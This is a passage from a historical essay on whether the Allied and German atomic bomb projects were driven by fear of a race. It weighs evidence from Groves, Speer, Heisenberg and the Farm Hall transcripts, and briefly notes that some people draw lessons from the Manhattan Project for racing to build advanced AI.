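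Workers broke ground for Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that used Berkeley's electromagnetic method, on 18 February 1943, while engineers were still changing the design of its vacuum tanks. Groves wanted the first 96 tanks running by 1 July. Copper was scarce, so the army borrowed silver from the Treasury for the magnet coils (almost 15,000 tons according to Gosling, over 12,000 according to Popp and colleagues). When the equipment started up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets short-circuited. Groves shut down the first unit on 15 December and sent its coils back to the manufacturer. Gosling blames much of this on the lack of a pilot plant, which Groves had skipped to save time, so repairs used up some of the time he had saved.

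Money could make up for such mistakes. The electricity for Y-12 up to September 1945 cost nearly $8 million, about twice what Germany spent on its entire uranium project (converted at 2.5 marks to the dollar). When Los Alamos warned in July 1943 that a bomb might need three times as much material as previously estimated, Groves doubled the size of the plant.

Running several enrichment methods at once helped in a way nobody had planned. By 1944 no enrichment plant was working well enough to supply a bomb alone, so Groves linked them, using uranium slightly enriched by one process as feed for another. He could use thermal diffusion, which the MAUD committee had dismissed, because the navy had kept working on it. He gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in the navy's own plant. By mid-August 1945 Oak Ridge had made about 70 kilograms of enriched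 uranium, enough for one bomb.

The urgency that mattered most was that of the officials who controlled the budget. Physicists at Chicago and Berkeley worked hard, but they would have produced only grams of material if Roosevelt, Bush and Groves had not been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on processes that might fail. On the Allied side, the best evidence for the motivation explanation is therefore what the state committed, more than how hard individual scientists worked.

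### What the Allies learned about Germany

American fear peaked in the middle of 1942. On 22 June Arthur Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also useful to Compton, who wanted a bigger programme. The fear also grew as the Americans became more confident that a bomb would work. In June 1942 the German authorities were reaching the opposite conclusion about their own project.

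Better information was available to anybody who knew where to look. Peierls says in a recording held by the American Institute of Physics that British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, what to watch for. He suggested tracking the movements of certain physicists, with Heisenberg at the top of the list. He was told that this suggestion was odd, since Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and there was no record of his leaving the country.

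Horrified, Peierls did some research of his own. A German physics journal printed every university's lecture lists each semester, and he reasoned that nobody could fake them, because people in the town would notice. Nearly all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, which would not have been true of Britain or America. Among the few exceptions was Heisenberg, who was not lecturing at Leipzig. A student there had also thanked somebody else for help with a paper on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program". The lists could not have revealed a secret factory, but a project on the American scale would have taken many physicists away from teaching.

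Official intelligence on the German project developed slowly. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes how scientists at first relied on their own contacts in Europe and learned little that anyone could act on. Groves took over the work in the summer of 1943. By the end of that year the British, who had a spy in German scientific publishing, had decided that the German project was making no real progress, because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow and they saw no sign of industrial construction.

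In January 1944 Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely but could not treat that as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. His caution was reasonable, since the British had found no bomb project but had not proved that none existed. It was also convenient, because he could use the remaining doubt to justify almost anything he wanted his project to do.

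Other senior officials were already describing the race differently. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it had been in a serious race early in the effort. Goudsmit reached his verdict from the Strasbourg papers in November, but Groves was not convinced until the following spring.

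### Carrying on without the German threat

There is little sign that the Allied project slowed as fear of a German bomb faded, though it should have if that fear was what kept it moving. On 4 July 1944, less than a month after Stimson had spoken of the race in the past tense, Groves met the Oak Ridge contractors in what Gosling describes as a mood touched by desperation. They approved a new and untried thirty-beam separator design because they were worried about running out of time before the war ended.

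By Wellerstein's account, the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realized by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. Only one of them left, a Polish physicist in the British team named Joseph Rotblat. He later wrote that once it was clear there was no race, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", though Wellerstein notes that Rotblat's biographer has found other reasons that may have contributed. Officials pressed Rotblat not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure could hardly have inspired others to follow. His colleagues stayed, although they could have drawn the same conclusion from what they knew.

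J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told his 1954 security hearing that he did not think he and his colleagues had ever worked harder at speeding up than between the German surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb. He was speaking nine years later and under interrogation, but production figures support his account. Oak Ridge made more than twice as much enriched uranium between mid-August and the end of 1945 as it had made before then. On 30 July Groves expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year. Los Alamos was already considering a more efficient weapon that would use both uranium and plutonium, but Groves wanted to keep to proven designs while the war lasted.

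Some of this was momentum. The factories existed, the material was finally arriving, and the scientists were weeks from learning whether several years of work had succeeded. Those were strong reasons to work hard whether or not an enemy had a bomb.

The leaders also had other aims. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan rather than Germany in mind. On 23 April 1945, two weeks before the German surrender, Groves (1945) set out the purpose of the bomb in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* without mentioning Germany. He wrote that the bomb should help to win "the present war more quickly" and save American lives and money. He added that a lasting American lead in atomic weapons would make the country safer and peace more likely.

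These aims were not entirely new. When Groves was trying to recruit DuPont in 1942, he argued that the bomb could affect the outcome of the war, and the MAUD committee had said much the same in 1941. The Allies had hoped to win sooner even while they feared losing, and they kept that hope after the fear had passed.

For some scientists the change meant a loss of purpose. In July 1945 Szilard, who had done much to start the project, organised a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. About 70 scientists signed it. Wellerstein argues that the views of people like Szilard had changed less than the project's goal, which moved from deterring Hitler to striking a country that had no such weapon. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a deterrent in 1940.

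Fear of Germany did a great deal to start the American project but was not essential to finishing it, which complicates the motivation explanation. The belief that a bomb could be ready in time to matter in the war, however, lasted from 1942 to August 1945.

### Was the race a mistake?

Some people who worry about a race to build advanced artificial intelligence see the Manhattan Project as a warning. They argue that the Allied scientists had no rival in the race, because Germany decided against a large programme in 1942, and that the scientists' campaign mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The project took about 0.4 per cent of American national output in its most expensive year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. People who hold this view conclude that AI researchers should be confident that a rival is racing before they join a crash programme.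 They also recommend that researchers be wary of secrecy, since it can keep a false belief from being corrected, and remember that such projects cannot succeed without expert help.

People who make this argument usually accept that the scientists had good reason to be afraid at the time. A common-sense reply is that the more avoidable mistake came later. Rotblat acted on information that others at Los Alamos also had, so people carried on in 1944 less because they misjudged the race than because they could not bring themselves to stop after investing so much. Better intelligence might have prevented the earlier misjudgment, but good intelligence changed very little in 1944.

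The argument about 1944 seems to me stronger, though the earlier decision matters more for the timing of the bomb. Roosevelt told Bush to speed up in October 1941, months before the German decision, so no spy could have reported it. Frisch and Peierls had also given a good reason not to wait for proof, which was that a country could not catch up quickly after the other side had a bomb. By the end of 1943, when the British were confident that Germany was not trying to build a bomb, Oak Ridge and Hanford were already being built, and 5,300 construction workers were living in the camp at Hanford.

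## How much did the German authorities and scientists want a bomb?

The German army was losing interest in an atomic bomb while the American government was committing itself to one. In a review of Mark Walker's latest book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) points out that the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 was pivotal for both projects. The Germans lowered the priority of theirs because they thought a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Americans expanded theirs in case the war lasted long enough for a bomb to decide it.

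### The army takes over, then loses its patron

Army Ordnance started quickly. In the spring of 1939 Erich Schumann, the head of its research department, told his staff to collect everything published on fission, stay in touch with the physics institutes and plan a test site at Gottow, south of Berlin. According to Popp and de Klerk, about ten days before the war the army drafted the Göttingen physicists at the core of Esau's group and took their equipment. It also wanted the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics. The institute's Dutch director, Peter Debye, refused to become a German citizen and left for the United States, and Army Ordnance put Diebner in charge. In *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, a study of the institute, Walker (2005) writes that its parent body, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, objected less to weapons research than to a director who fell short of its scientific standards.

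General Karl Becker, the head of Army Ordnance, was behind the takeover. He was a trained chemist with a professorship and had been president of the Reich Research Council since 1937, so he was the senior officer most likely to take a long-term interest in fission. In April 1940 the High Command blamed his office for a shortage of ammunition, and Becker killed himself. Popp and colleagues think nobody will ever know what he intended for the uranium project.

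His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science. That summer German physicists learned from an American paper that a pile would produce element 94, but the project did not change. In his memoirs, written in 1947, Leeb spent 13 lines on the whole research department and left the uranium project out of his list of the office's wartime achievements. He recalled that Army Ordnance had not expected a bomb during the war with the research resources it had. He was much more worried about Nazi Party officials interfering in the army's choice of weapons. Diebner held the lowest rank open to officials with a university degree, and Schumann used to call the project "atomic nonsense".

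The authorities did not give the project much priority in practice either. In 1941 the armed forces called up ten of the physics institute's younger staff, including almost all the doctoral students who worked directly on uranium. Paul Müller and Karl-Heinz Höcker, two young theorists who had been doing most of the calculations, also had to join the army. Müller died in Russia, but Höcker returned to his research. The project also got little uranium, although it was not scarce in Germany. Popp and de Klerk write that the Germans shipped 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from a Belgian company's stocks during the war and gave none of it to the project, which had to rely on Czech ore.

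### When will it be ready?

For the first two years of the war, Germany seemed to be winning without new weapons. Then in the winter of 1941–42 the Soviet army counterattacked outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. Walker writes for PBS that Army Ordnance only then asked its scientists how soon it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would need a great deal of resources and could not be ready soon.

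The German army took more than two years to ask, while Vannevar Bush had been pressing American panels for an answer since the spring of 1941.

The answer mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because Hitler had just ordered more efficient arms production. In early December 1941 Schumann called a meeting to discuss a demand that Army Ordnance concentrate on projects that would give results within nine months. Neither the German uranium project nor the American one could have met that deadline. Fermi's pile was still a year away and the first American bomb more than three and a half years away. Army Ordnance was choosing weapons for a war that had become urgent, which counted against a bomb. The same events pushed Roosevelt towards building one, but he had been told in a British report that a bomb could be ready in time.

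Walker argues that Army Ordnance made the decisive choice when it decided to continue the laboratory work but not to pay for industrial plants. Nobody reopened the question later. Walker attributes the decision to Germany's urgent military situation, competing demands on resources and a shortage of materials such as moderators. None of these reasons involves doubt about whether a bomb would work.

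### February 1942

Army Ordnance summed up its research in a report of about 150 pages for a conference in Berlin from 26 to 28 February 1942. Walker thinks Diebner and younger project scientists probably wrote it. They strongly recommended an industrial effort to build a working pile and make fissile material, but admitted that a bomb was a distant prospect. They thought a bomb would probably need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive.

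That sounds like a clear proposal that the authorities refused, which would count against the idea that nobody tried to convince the state, but Popp and colleagues read it differently. They separate the opening overview and closing remarks, which praise element 94 as an explosive, from the technical chapters, which make no use of it and mention it only in an appendix that cites no research on it. The plan for future work also put the bomb last. The scientists would first build a self-sustaining pile, once they had enough uranium and heavy water. They would then turn it into a practical machine, look at military uses such as ship propulsion, and work on an explosive, whose prospects they could not yet reliably assess.

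Both readings can be right. The scientists wanted more money for piles and used the possibility of a bomb to argue for it, but their report gave officials no date, cost or design. Even an official who took the recommendation seriously would not have known what he was being asked to fund. By contrast, the MAUD report had given Bush a method, a rough size and a date.

Walker dates the army's decision to more than half a year before June 1942, so the February report came after it, unless Army Ordnance had seen an earlier version. But Popp and de Klerk describe the December meeting as the start of a process that ended with the army's withdrawal. If the army had already decided, the report may have been an attempt to interest whoever took over the project more than a proposal to the army.

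On 26 February Heisenberg spoke to senior research officials in Berlin. The Education Ministry, which was taking over the project from the army, had organised the lectures and invited Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who declined. Heisenberg's text survives, translated as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, and contains no equations. He compared the neutrons in uranium to a population in which fission was marriage and capture was death. In natural uranium the deaths far outnumber the births, so the population dies out. The remedies were to raise the number of marriages by enriching the uranium or to reduce the deaths with a moderator.

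Heisenberg told the officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. He said a working pile could drive ships, and would especially suit submarines because it used no oxygen. It would also produce element 94, which he added was very probably just as powerful an explosive and much easier to extract. He did not say how much explosive a bomb would need, when one might be ready or what it would cost. He thanked the army for its support, but did not ask for an industrial programme.

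At Farm Hall Heisenberg recalled the February 1942 lecture as the occasion when he and his colleagues convinced the education minister, Bernhard Rust, that they had "absolutely definite proof that it could be done". The historian David Cassidy, who introduced the published lecture, thinks "it" probably meant a bomb. If so, the officials responsible for the project knew by then that a bomb was possible, but the lecture gave them no reason to hurry, and little followed.

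### What Speer did and did not decide

Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met generals and members of the Uranium Club on 4 June 1942, in the best-known meeting of the German project. Some people in the armed forces had become interested in a bomb by then. Heisenberg spoke again, and Speer concluded that there would be no bomb during the war. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who had helped to arrange the meeting, later remembered the scientists' presentation as unconvincing.

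In a 1946 article, Heisenberg traced the decision to keep the work at laboratory scale to the June 1942 meeting with Speer. Walker says Army Ordnance had already made that decision by itself. He suggests that Heisenberg preferred his own version because he had played a large part in the meeting and because, after the war, he wanted to distance himself and his colleagues from the army officials who had run the project. Heisenberg's version persists in the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, which says that the project was dropped after the researchers told Speer that a bomb would take at least three to five years.

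Walker's correction weakens the idea that one unenthusiastic talk by Heisenberg kept Germany from getting a bomb. But the meeting still mattered, because Speer had the influence to reverse the army's decision and was looking for something to support. He offered to use all his powers to build cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that physicists needed to study element 94, at least as big as the American ones. Heisenberg declined, saying that the Germans lacked experience with them. Popp and de Klerk call this answer nonsensical, since Walther Bothe was already building a cyclotron in Heidelberg and one of his colleagues had worked with them in California. According to Popp and colleagues, Speer soon backed the V-2 rocket instead.

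Heisenberg explained his pessimism in a post-war interview quoted on the website of Haigerloch, the town where the last German pile stood. He said that getting enough heavy water would have taken one to three years, and making enough plutonium another three. The scientists could therefore tell the government "with the best conscience in the world" that a bomb was not possible "within five years or so", which put a German bomb in about 1947. The estimate was fair for a country with little heavy water, since the Americans, with far greater resources, took three years from the founding of the Manhattan Engineer District. But it was also based on the pace at which the Germans were already working. Heisenberg said in the same interview that even when they knew in principle how to make a bomb, "we did not make a serious effort in this direction".

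After the army withdrew, the project belonged to the Reich Research Council, now under Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. Officials still classed the work as important to the war. Heisenberg became director of the physics institute that summer. Esau took charge of nuclear physics again in November 1942, and Walther Gerlach, an experimental physicist from Munich, replaced him about a year later. Diebner kept running experiments at Gottow throughout.

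### How the scientists worked

The members of the Uranium Club remained civilians in their own institutes, on their normal salaries. The state classed the senior scientists as indispensable, which kept them and their closest collaborators out of the army. Popp and de Klerk think the members had better working conditions than at any time in the previous 20 years, and did not want to risk them by complaining or making ambitious proposals. The members' secret reports never asked for more money, staff or equipment.

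Nobody organised the scientists to work quickly. The 22 institutes worked largely apart, and groups working on the same problem never met to compare results. Early in 1940 Army Ordnance ordered the groups to keep their findings secret even from one another, although it sometimes circulated reports. The team in Leipzig that carried out Heisenberg's pile experiments consisted of Robert Döpel, his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician. A group in Vienna could choose its own research as long as it measured nuclear data.

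Political mistrust also divided the scientists. Schumann, Diebner and some others belonged to the Nazi Party or supported it, while Hahn, Harteck, Heisenberg and Gerlach did not. The SS had investigated Heisenberg for a year in the late 1930s, after a Nazi physicist attacked him for supporting relativity. When Diebner arrived at the Berlin institute, Karl Wirtz, an experimental physicist there, was horrified to "have Nazis in the institute". The staff also looked down on Diebner as a scientist. They brought in Heisenberg as an adviser, and he soon set the direction of the work.

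Heisenberg and Diebner became bitter rivals, Heisenberg working with layers of uranium and Diebner with cubes. In *Mark Walker's "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"* (Zeringue, 2024), a blog post about the book, Walker calls the younger men who worked on cubes "an upstart group". Heisenberg had already used his prestige and connections to get ahead of Bothe and Harteck when they proposed their own pile experiments.

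The rivalry split the project's materials between the two groups. According to the list of experiments in *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs* (Popp, 2021), in 1943 the Berlin group used up to 2.2 tonnes of uranium and 1.5 tonnes of heavy water, while Diebner's had 540 kilograms of uranium and 525 litres of heavy water. Wirtz wrote after the war that a single experiment with all the uranium and heavy water could have reached a self-sustaining reaction. He may have been too optimistic, but nobody discussed trying it, and a government that badly wanted a reactor would have made the two groups share.

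Popp and de Klerk estimate that about three quarters of the Uranium Club's work was basic science, such as new measuring techniques and nuclear data. Their estimate comes from scientific reviews that Germans wrote for the Allies after the war. It needs some care, because anybody designing a reactor needs nuclear data, and German scientists writing for an occupying power had good reason to emphasise the harmless part of their work. Still, it is hard to imagine a project that was trying to produce a weapon devoting so much of its work to basic science.

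Heisenberg's other interests are easier to document. Walker writes in his study of the institute that Heisenberg largely lost interest in pile theory after finishing his reports of 1939 and 1940. In 1941 and 1942 he organised a colloquium on cosmic rays, the high-energy particles that reach the Earth from space, and published its 15 lectures as a book in 1943. He published three long papers on the theory of elementary particles in 1943 and 1944, and travelled abroad to lecture. Reed notes that Heisenberg felt his work was irrelevant. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by members of the Uranium Club.

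Thinking about uranium would not have made Heisenberg's heavy water arrive any sooner, but while he waited he could have worked out the theory of a bomb on paper. He worked on elementary particles instead.

The scientists also had good reason not to show too much enthusiasm. Esau warned them that if they talked too much about a bomb, they might spend two years behind barbed wire working on it. If there was still no bomb after that, he said, "you are lost". A scientist therefore had reason to ask for very little, even if he wanted Germany to win and thought a bomb was possible.

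### Were they in a race?

The Germans had some evidence that others were working on uranium. In his February 1942 lecture, Heisenberg told the officials that American research also seemed to be concentrating on enrichment, "with considerable emphasis". At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker remembered a letter from 1940 in which a colleague said he was separating isotopes with General Electric. Heisenberg said he had had an informant in Switzerland who reported on lectures at a physics institute there and once told him that the Americans had built a heavy water plant.

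None of this alarmed them. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, searched the Farm Hall transcripts for signs of foreign intelligence and found little. Gerlach, who might have been expected to know the most, said that all the information they received was "absurd". Heisenberg said that an official had asked him in 1944 about a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one version he had answered that it was impossible, and in another that it was "absolutely possible". Wellerstein also warns that only an English translation survives, that the men may have suspected the microphones, and that Diebner hardly spoke.

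In early 1945 somebody in Germany sent a German agent a list of technical questions about the American project. The FBI secretly controlled the agent's radio, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, reported the questions that February. The sender asked where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories used large amounts of uranium, how they protected staff from neutrons and how they coated uranium rods, but did not ask about enrichment. Wellerstein points out that these are the questions of somebody who was trying to build a reactor and did not know that the Americans already had huge graphite ones at Hanford.

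The Germans had missed a simpler clue when American and British journals stopped publishing on fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov concluded from this silence that the Americans must be working on fission in secret. At Farm Hall, Hahn also mentioned the silence, but only after Hiroshima. The German authorities were less careful about their own secrets. They let a chemist publish his separation of element 93 in 1942, and in 1944 they published a secret report on the half-life of uranium-238, apparently unchanged. Oppenheimer read it that March and thought it might be a deliberate deception, but more likely nobody in Berlin thought the report worth hiding.

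The Germans believed that they were ahead. According to Wellerstein, they expected the Allies to be eager to buy their pile research after the war, and never seem to have checked whether they had a lead. They thought a bomb could not be built during the war, so it seemed safe to assume that the Americans could not build one either. Arthur Compton reasoned the same way in June 1942 and reached the opposite conclusion, because he thought a bomb could be built. Neither side knew much about the other, and each judged its rival by its own expectations. The Germans' lack of fear was therefore partly a result of thinking a bomb impractical, and cannot fully explain why they thought so.

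### Did the scientists "try"?

Walker and his critics agree that the Nazi state did not try to build a bomb, but disagree about whether the scientists did. In a passage from his 2024 book that Popp and colleagues quote, Walker writes that the state did not try, if trying means an industrial effort, but that the scientists did, if it means working as hard as they could with the materials and resources they had. Popp and colleagues "disagree sharply" with the claim about the scientists.

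Popp and colleagues' best evidence that the Germans did not much want a bomb is that nobody in Germany worked on the bomb itself. Frisch and Peierls, who had learned their physics from many of the same teachers as the members of the Uranium Club, wrote their memorandum on the bomb without being asked. Popp and colleagues think the Germans were more than capable of the same work, but in more than five years no one did it.

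Plutonium is a less clear case. Walker once wrote that nobody tried harder than Hahn to make small samples of it. Popp and colleagues reply that Hahn could not have succeeded, because without a cyclotron he could make only trillionths of a gram, and plutonium decays too slowly for him to have detected so little. This shows that his attempts were bound to fail, but it doesn't show that he never tried. In 1941 von Weizsäcker applied for a patent on a pile that would make the new explosive, so the Germans did not simply ignore the idea, but they did little to pursue it, and Heisenberg turned down the cyclotrons that would have helped.

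Walker's position is closer to theirs than the quotation suggests. In his article for PBS he concedes that most of the scientists, apart from those who worked on Diebner's device at the end of the war, could have pushed harder for a bomb. That is compatible with the quotation if the quotation is about the research as a whole. The scientists kept building piles for five years despite scarce materials, air raids and evacuations, and Harteck worked on centrifuges to enrich uranium until the end of the war.

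"As hard as they could" seems too generous even for the work on the piles, because the heavy water was divided and Heisenberg was also doing other research. But Heisenberg was only one part of the project, and Walker complains that both Goudsmit and Heisenberg himself exaggerated his importance. Heisenberg's papers on elementary particles don't show how hard Döpel or Harteck worked.

Reed also disputes Walker's claim that by the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics either. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the MAUD report and the American panel's report of November 1941 had together dealt with critical mass, explosive yield, triggering and the danger of the bomb going off too early. Nothing comparable existed in Germany. But Reed thinks a German bomb was impossible anyway, so what Heisenberg knew about bomb physics hardly matters.

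Popp and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about the bomb, but their explanation for the lack of interest is more tentative. They say that Army Ordnance had asked Heisenberg for a source of power, and that it was reasonable for the army not to want a weapons programme with such poor prospects. That explains why no one ordered work on a bomb, but not why the German physicists didn't pursue one without orders, as Frisch and Peierls did. Popp and colleagues wonder whether the physicists were deliberately keeping their distance from a brutal regime, but admit that this is speculation.

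## Did the German scientists hold back on purpose?

Heisenberg was the first to suggest in print that the German scientists had held back on purpose. In November 1946 he published an account of the uranium project in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*, and *Nature* published an English version the following year. In most of the article he blames a lack of time and resources. He wrote that to win enough support, the experts would have had to promise early results they knew they could not deliver. In the last paragraph, though, he added that the physicists had tried from the beginning to keep control of the project and had used their influence to steer it away from weapons. If he was right, they could have done more to build a bomb and chose not to.

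Walker compared the article with Heisenberg's surviving draft. In the draft, Heisenberg wrote flatly that a working pile could produce material for nuclear explosives. In print, he said only that von Weizsäcker's work had made this more probable, and that nobody had discussed its "practical execution" at the time. A reader could take that to mean that the scientists had avoided the subject. In his essay *Getting even with Heisenberg*, Landsman (2002) found a stronger claim in the biography by Heisenberg's wife, Elisabeth, who quotes him as saying that the scientists had kept to themselves that a pile would make plutonium. But he had told official audiences about it at least twice in 1942.

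### From Jungk to Powers

In *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* (1956), the journalist Robert Jungk turned Heisenberg's hint into a story in which the German physicists refrained from making a bomb for moral reasons. Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books that he knew of no evidence that Heisenberg had ever made this claim in public, but that Heisenberg had never repudiated it either. According to Landsman, Jungk later gave up his heroic portrait of Heisenberg. David Irving, who later became notorious as a Holocaust denier, interviewed or wrote to nearly all the main participants for a history published in 1967. He found no sign that their scruples would ever have outweighed their curiosity.

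Thomas Powers revived the idea in a more specific form in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg had deliberately withheld information from the authorities and his own colleagues, and had kept insisting that a bomb was too difficult, in order to stop Germany from building one. Powers had some wartime testimony to support this. The physicist Fritz Houtermans sent word to the United States through an emigrating colleague that many German physicists were working on a bomb but that Heisenberg was trying to delay it. Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor who lived in Germany on forged papers, told the Alsos mission in 1945 that Heisenberg belonged to a group who had written to colleagues abroad at the start of the war, promising to do only basic research.

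Neither piece of testimony is strong. Peierls pointed out that Houtermans was not part of the project and that the first half of his message was wrong, since nobody was working on a bomb. There is therefore little reason to trust the second half. A letter like the one Rosbaud described would be much better evidence, because its author would have written it before anybody knew how the war would end. Popp and de Klerk looked for the letter in the surviving papers of W. G. Burgers, a professor at Delft who was supposed to have received it, but did not find it.

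Powers also treated Heisenberg's silence about bomb design as a sign of concealment. Peierls asked why Heisenberg should have discussed the subject with his colleagues when nobody was planning to build a bomb. Powers's theory depends on Heisenberg having known more than he told them, and the best evidence about that comes from the months when the British were secretly listening to his conversations.

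### How far can the Farm Hall transcripts be trusted?

The ten men at Farm Hall were Heisenberg, von Weizsäcker, Harteck, Wirtz, Diebner, Gerlach, Hahn, Max von Laue, Erich Bagge and Horst Korsching. Bagge and Korsching were younger physicists who had worked on isotope separation. Von Laue, a Nobel laureate, had done no fission research. The Allies held him and Hahn partly because they wanted both men to influence the rebuilding of German science.

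In *Bomb Apologetics*, their annotated selection from the transcripts, Bernstein and Cassidy report that the British listeners transcribed and translated only the conversations that seemed to have special intelligence value. Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, then summarised and excerpted the English text in reports every week or two, and sent the first copy to Groves. According to Europhysics News (2007), the staff translated the recordings on the spot. Groves quoted a few passages in his 1962 memoirs, but the reports became public only in 1992, after scholars petitioned for their release. Jungk therefore wrote without them, and the authorities gave Irving no access.

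The transcripts are thus excerpts from a translation. Rittner put question marks after some names and attributed one line to an unidentified voice. Much of what survives of Hahn and Heisenberg's long private talk on the night of 6 August is Rittner's summary. The German text survives for at least one important item, Heisenberg's lecture to the others on 14 August about the physics of the bomb.

On the other hand, the men were not ready for the news. Goudsmit had orders to tell captured scientists nothing about the American project, as Bernstein noted in The New York Review of Books, and they still believed they were ahead. Bagge complained that evening that Goudsmit had "led us up the garden path". They also seem to have spoken freely. In his bedroom, Gerlach told Hahn that they must not say in front of the two English officers that they ought to have done more. He would hardly have said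 this if he had suspected a microphone. Their first reactions are therefore better evidence than anything they said after they began to think about their reputations, within a day.

### What the scientists said on 6 and 7 August

*Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces much of Rittner's report on that evening. At dinner several of the men refused to believe the news. The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them, and they began to argue about why Germany had no bomb.

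Korsching said that the Americans could cooperate on a tremendous scale, which would have been impossible in Germany because "each one said that the other was unimportant". Gerlach shouted at him that this was untrue. Later, when Gerlach was out of the room, Wirtz said that Korsching was right, and that Gerlach and Diebner had worked against the Berlin group the whole time and had even tried to take its pile away in the end.

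Harteck thought the difference was one of scale, and said that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workmen on separating isotopes. Von Weizsäcker asked how many had worked on the V-weapons, and Diebner answered that thousands had. Heisenberg then made his remark about lacking the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. In context, he seems to have meant the nerve to demand a huge workforce from a government that might punish failure, though out of context the phrase can sound like a matter of conscience. Later that night, Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb without success, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off".

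Von Weizsäcker told Heisenberg he believed that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle", a claim Jungk later made famous. He said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Hahn replied, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed."

Hahn had good reason for his disbelief, because von Weizsäcker moved away from this explanation the same evening. He said the Germans might not have got as far as the Allies even if they had received everything they asked for, because they had all been convinced that a bomb could not be finished during the war. Then he suggested that with an earlier start they might have had one in the winter of 1944–45. He urged the others to admit that they "didn't want to succeed", and added that if they had wanted to, the Allies would have smashed the factories. After midnight he said that even the scientists had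 thought it couldn't be done.

That last remark led to an argument about the beginning of the war. Bagge reminded him of a meeting in Berlin in September 1939. As Bagge remembered it, Bothe had stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done", and Hans Geiger, another senior physicist, had agreed that if there was the slightest chance, they must try. Von Weizsäcker insisted that half of those present had been against it. Harteck recalled that a third of those who understood the subject had spoken against it, as had everyone who did not understand it. All three accounts include some opposition in 1939, but none of the men said that the opposition was moral. Harteck said only that they had realised it was "a frightfully dangerous thing".

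Heisenberg's position was more consistent. He said he had been absolutely convinced that they could build a pile but had never thought they would make a bomb, and at the bottom of his heart he had been glad. He also said that the scientists had not been "100% anxious to do it", and that the state trusted them so little that they would have had trouble getting it through anyway. Bernstein and Cassidy doubt this claim of distrust, since by 1942 the state trusted Heisenberg enough to let him travel to occupied countries and to Switzerland.

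According to Rittner's summary, Heisenberg told Hahn privately that the German scientists might have succeeded if they had been in the same moral position as the Americans and had thought that nothing mattered except that Hitler should win, but that they had not wanted him to win. He thought Gerlach was the only one of them who had really wanted a German victory. This is the best evidence for restraint in the transcripts, because Heisenberg was talking to a single friend who did not need an excuse. But it doesn't fit what several physicists whom he visited abroad during the war remembered. Landsman writes that they recalled Heisenberg expecting a German victory until 1943 and thinking it the best outcome available.

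### How the story took shape

On the morning of 7 August the men read the newspapers, and von Weizsäcker told von Laue that it would be a long time before they could clear themselves in the eyes of their countrymen. He suggested history would record that the Americans and the English had made a bomb, while the Germans under Hitler had produced "a workable engine", by which he meant a pile. He said the peaceful development had taken place in Germany and the Allies had developed "this ghastly weapon of war". But the Germans had not produced a working pile, and they had told their army about its military uses. Bernstein and Cassidy see this remark as the full form of the later claim that the Germans had refused to work on a bomb.

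In a letter to Rosbaud on 4 April 1959, von Laue described how the claim arose. He wrote that during conversations at the table, the group developed the *Lesart*, or version, that the German physicists had not wanted the bomb, "either because it was impossible to achieve it" during the war or because they simply did not want it. Von Weizsäcker led these discussions, and Heisenberg was mostly silent. Von Laue heard nobody mention "any ethical point of view".

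Von Laue is a valuable witness because he was there and had no part in the project to defend. But he wrote his letter nearly 14 years later, and it needs some correction. Von Weizsäcker had said "on principle" within hours of the news, so the group at table can only have refined an existing claim. Not all of them adopted it. In their joint statement at Farm Hall, the ten men mainly said that Germany did not have the resources to produce a bomb.

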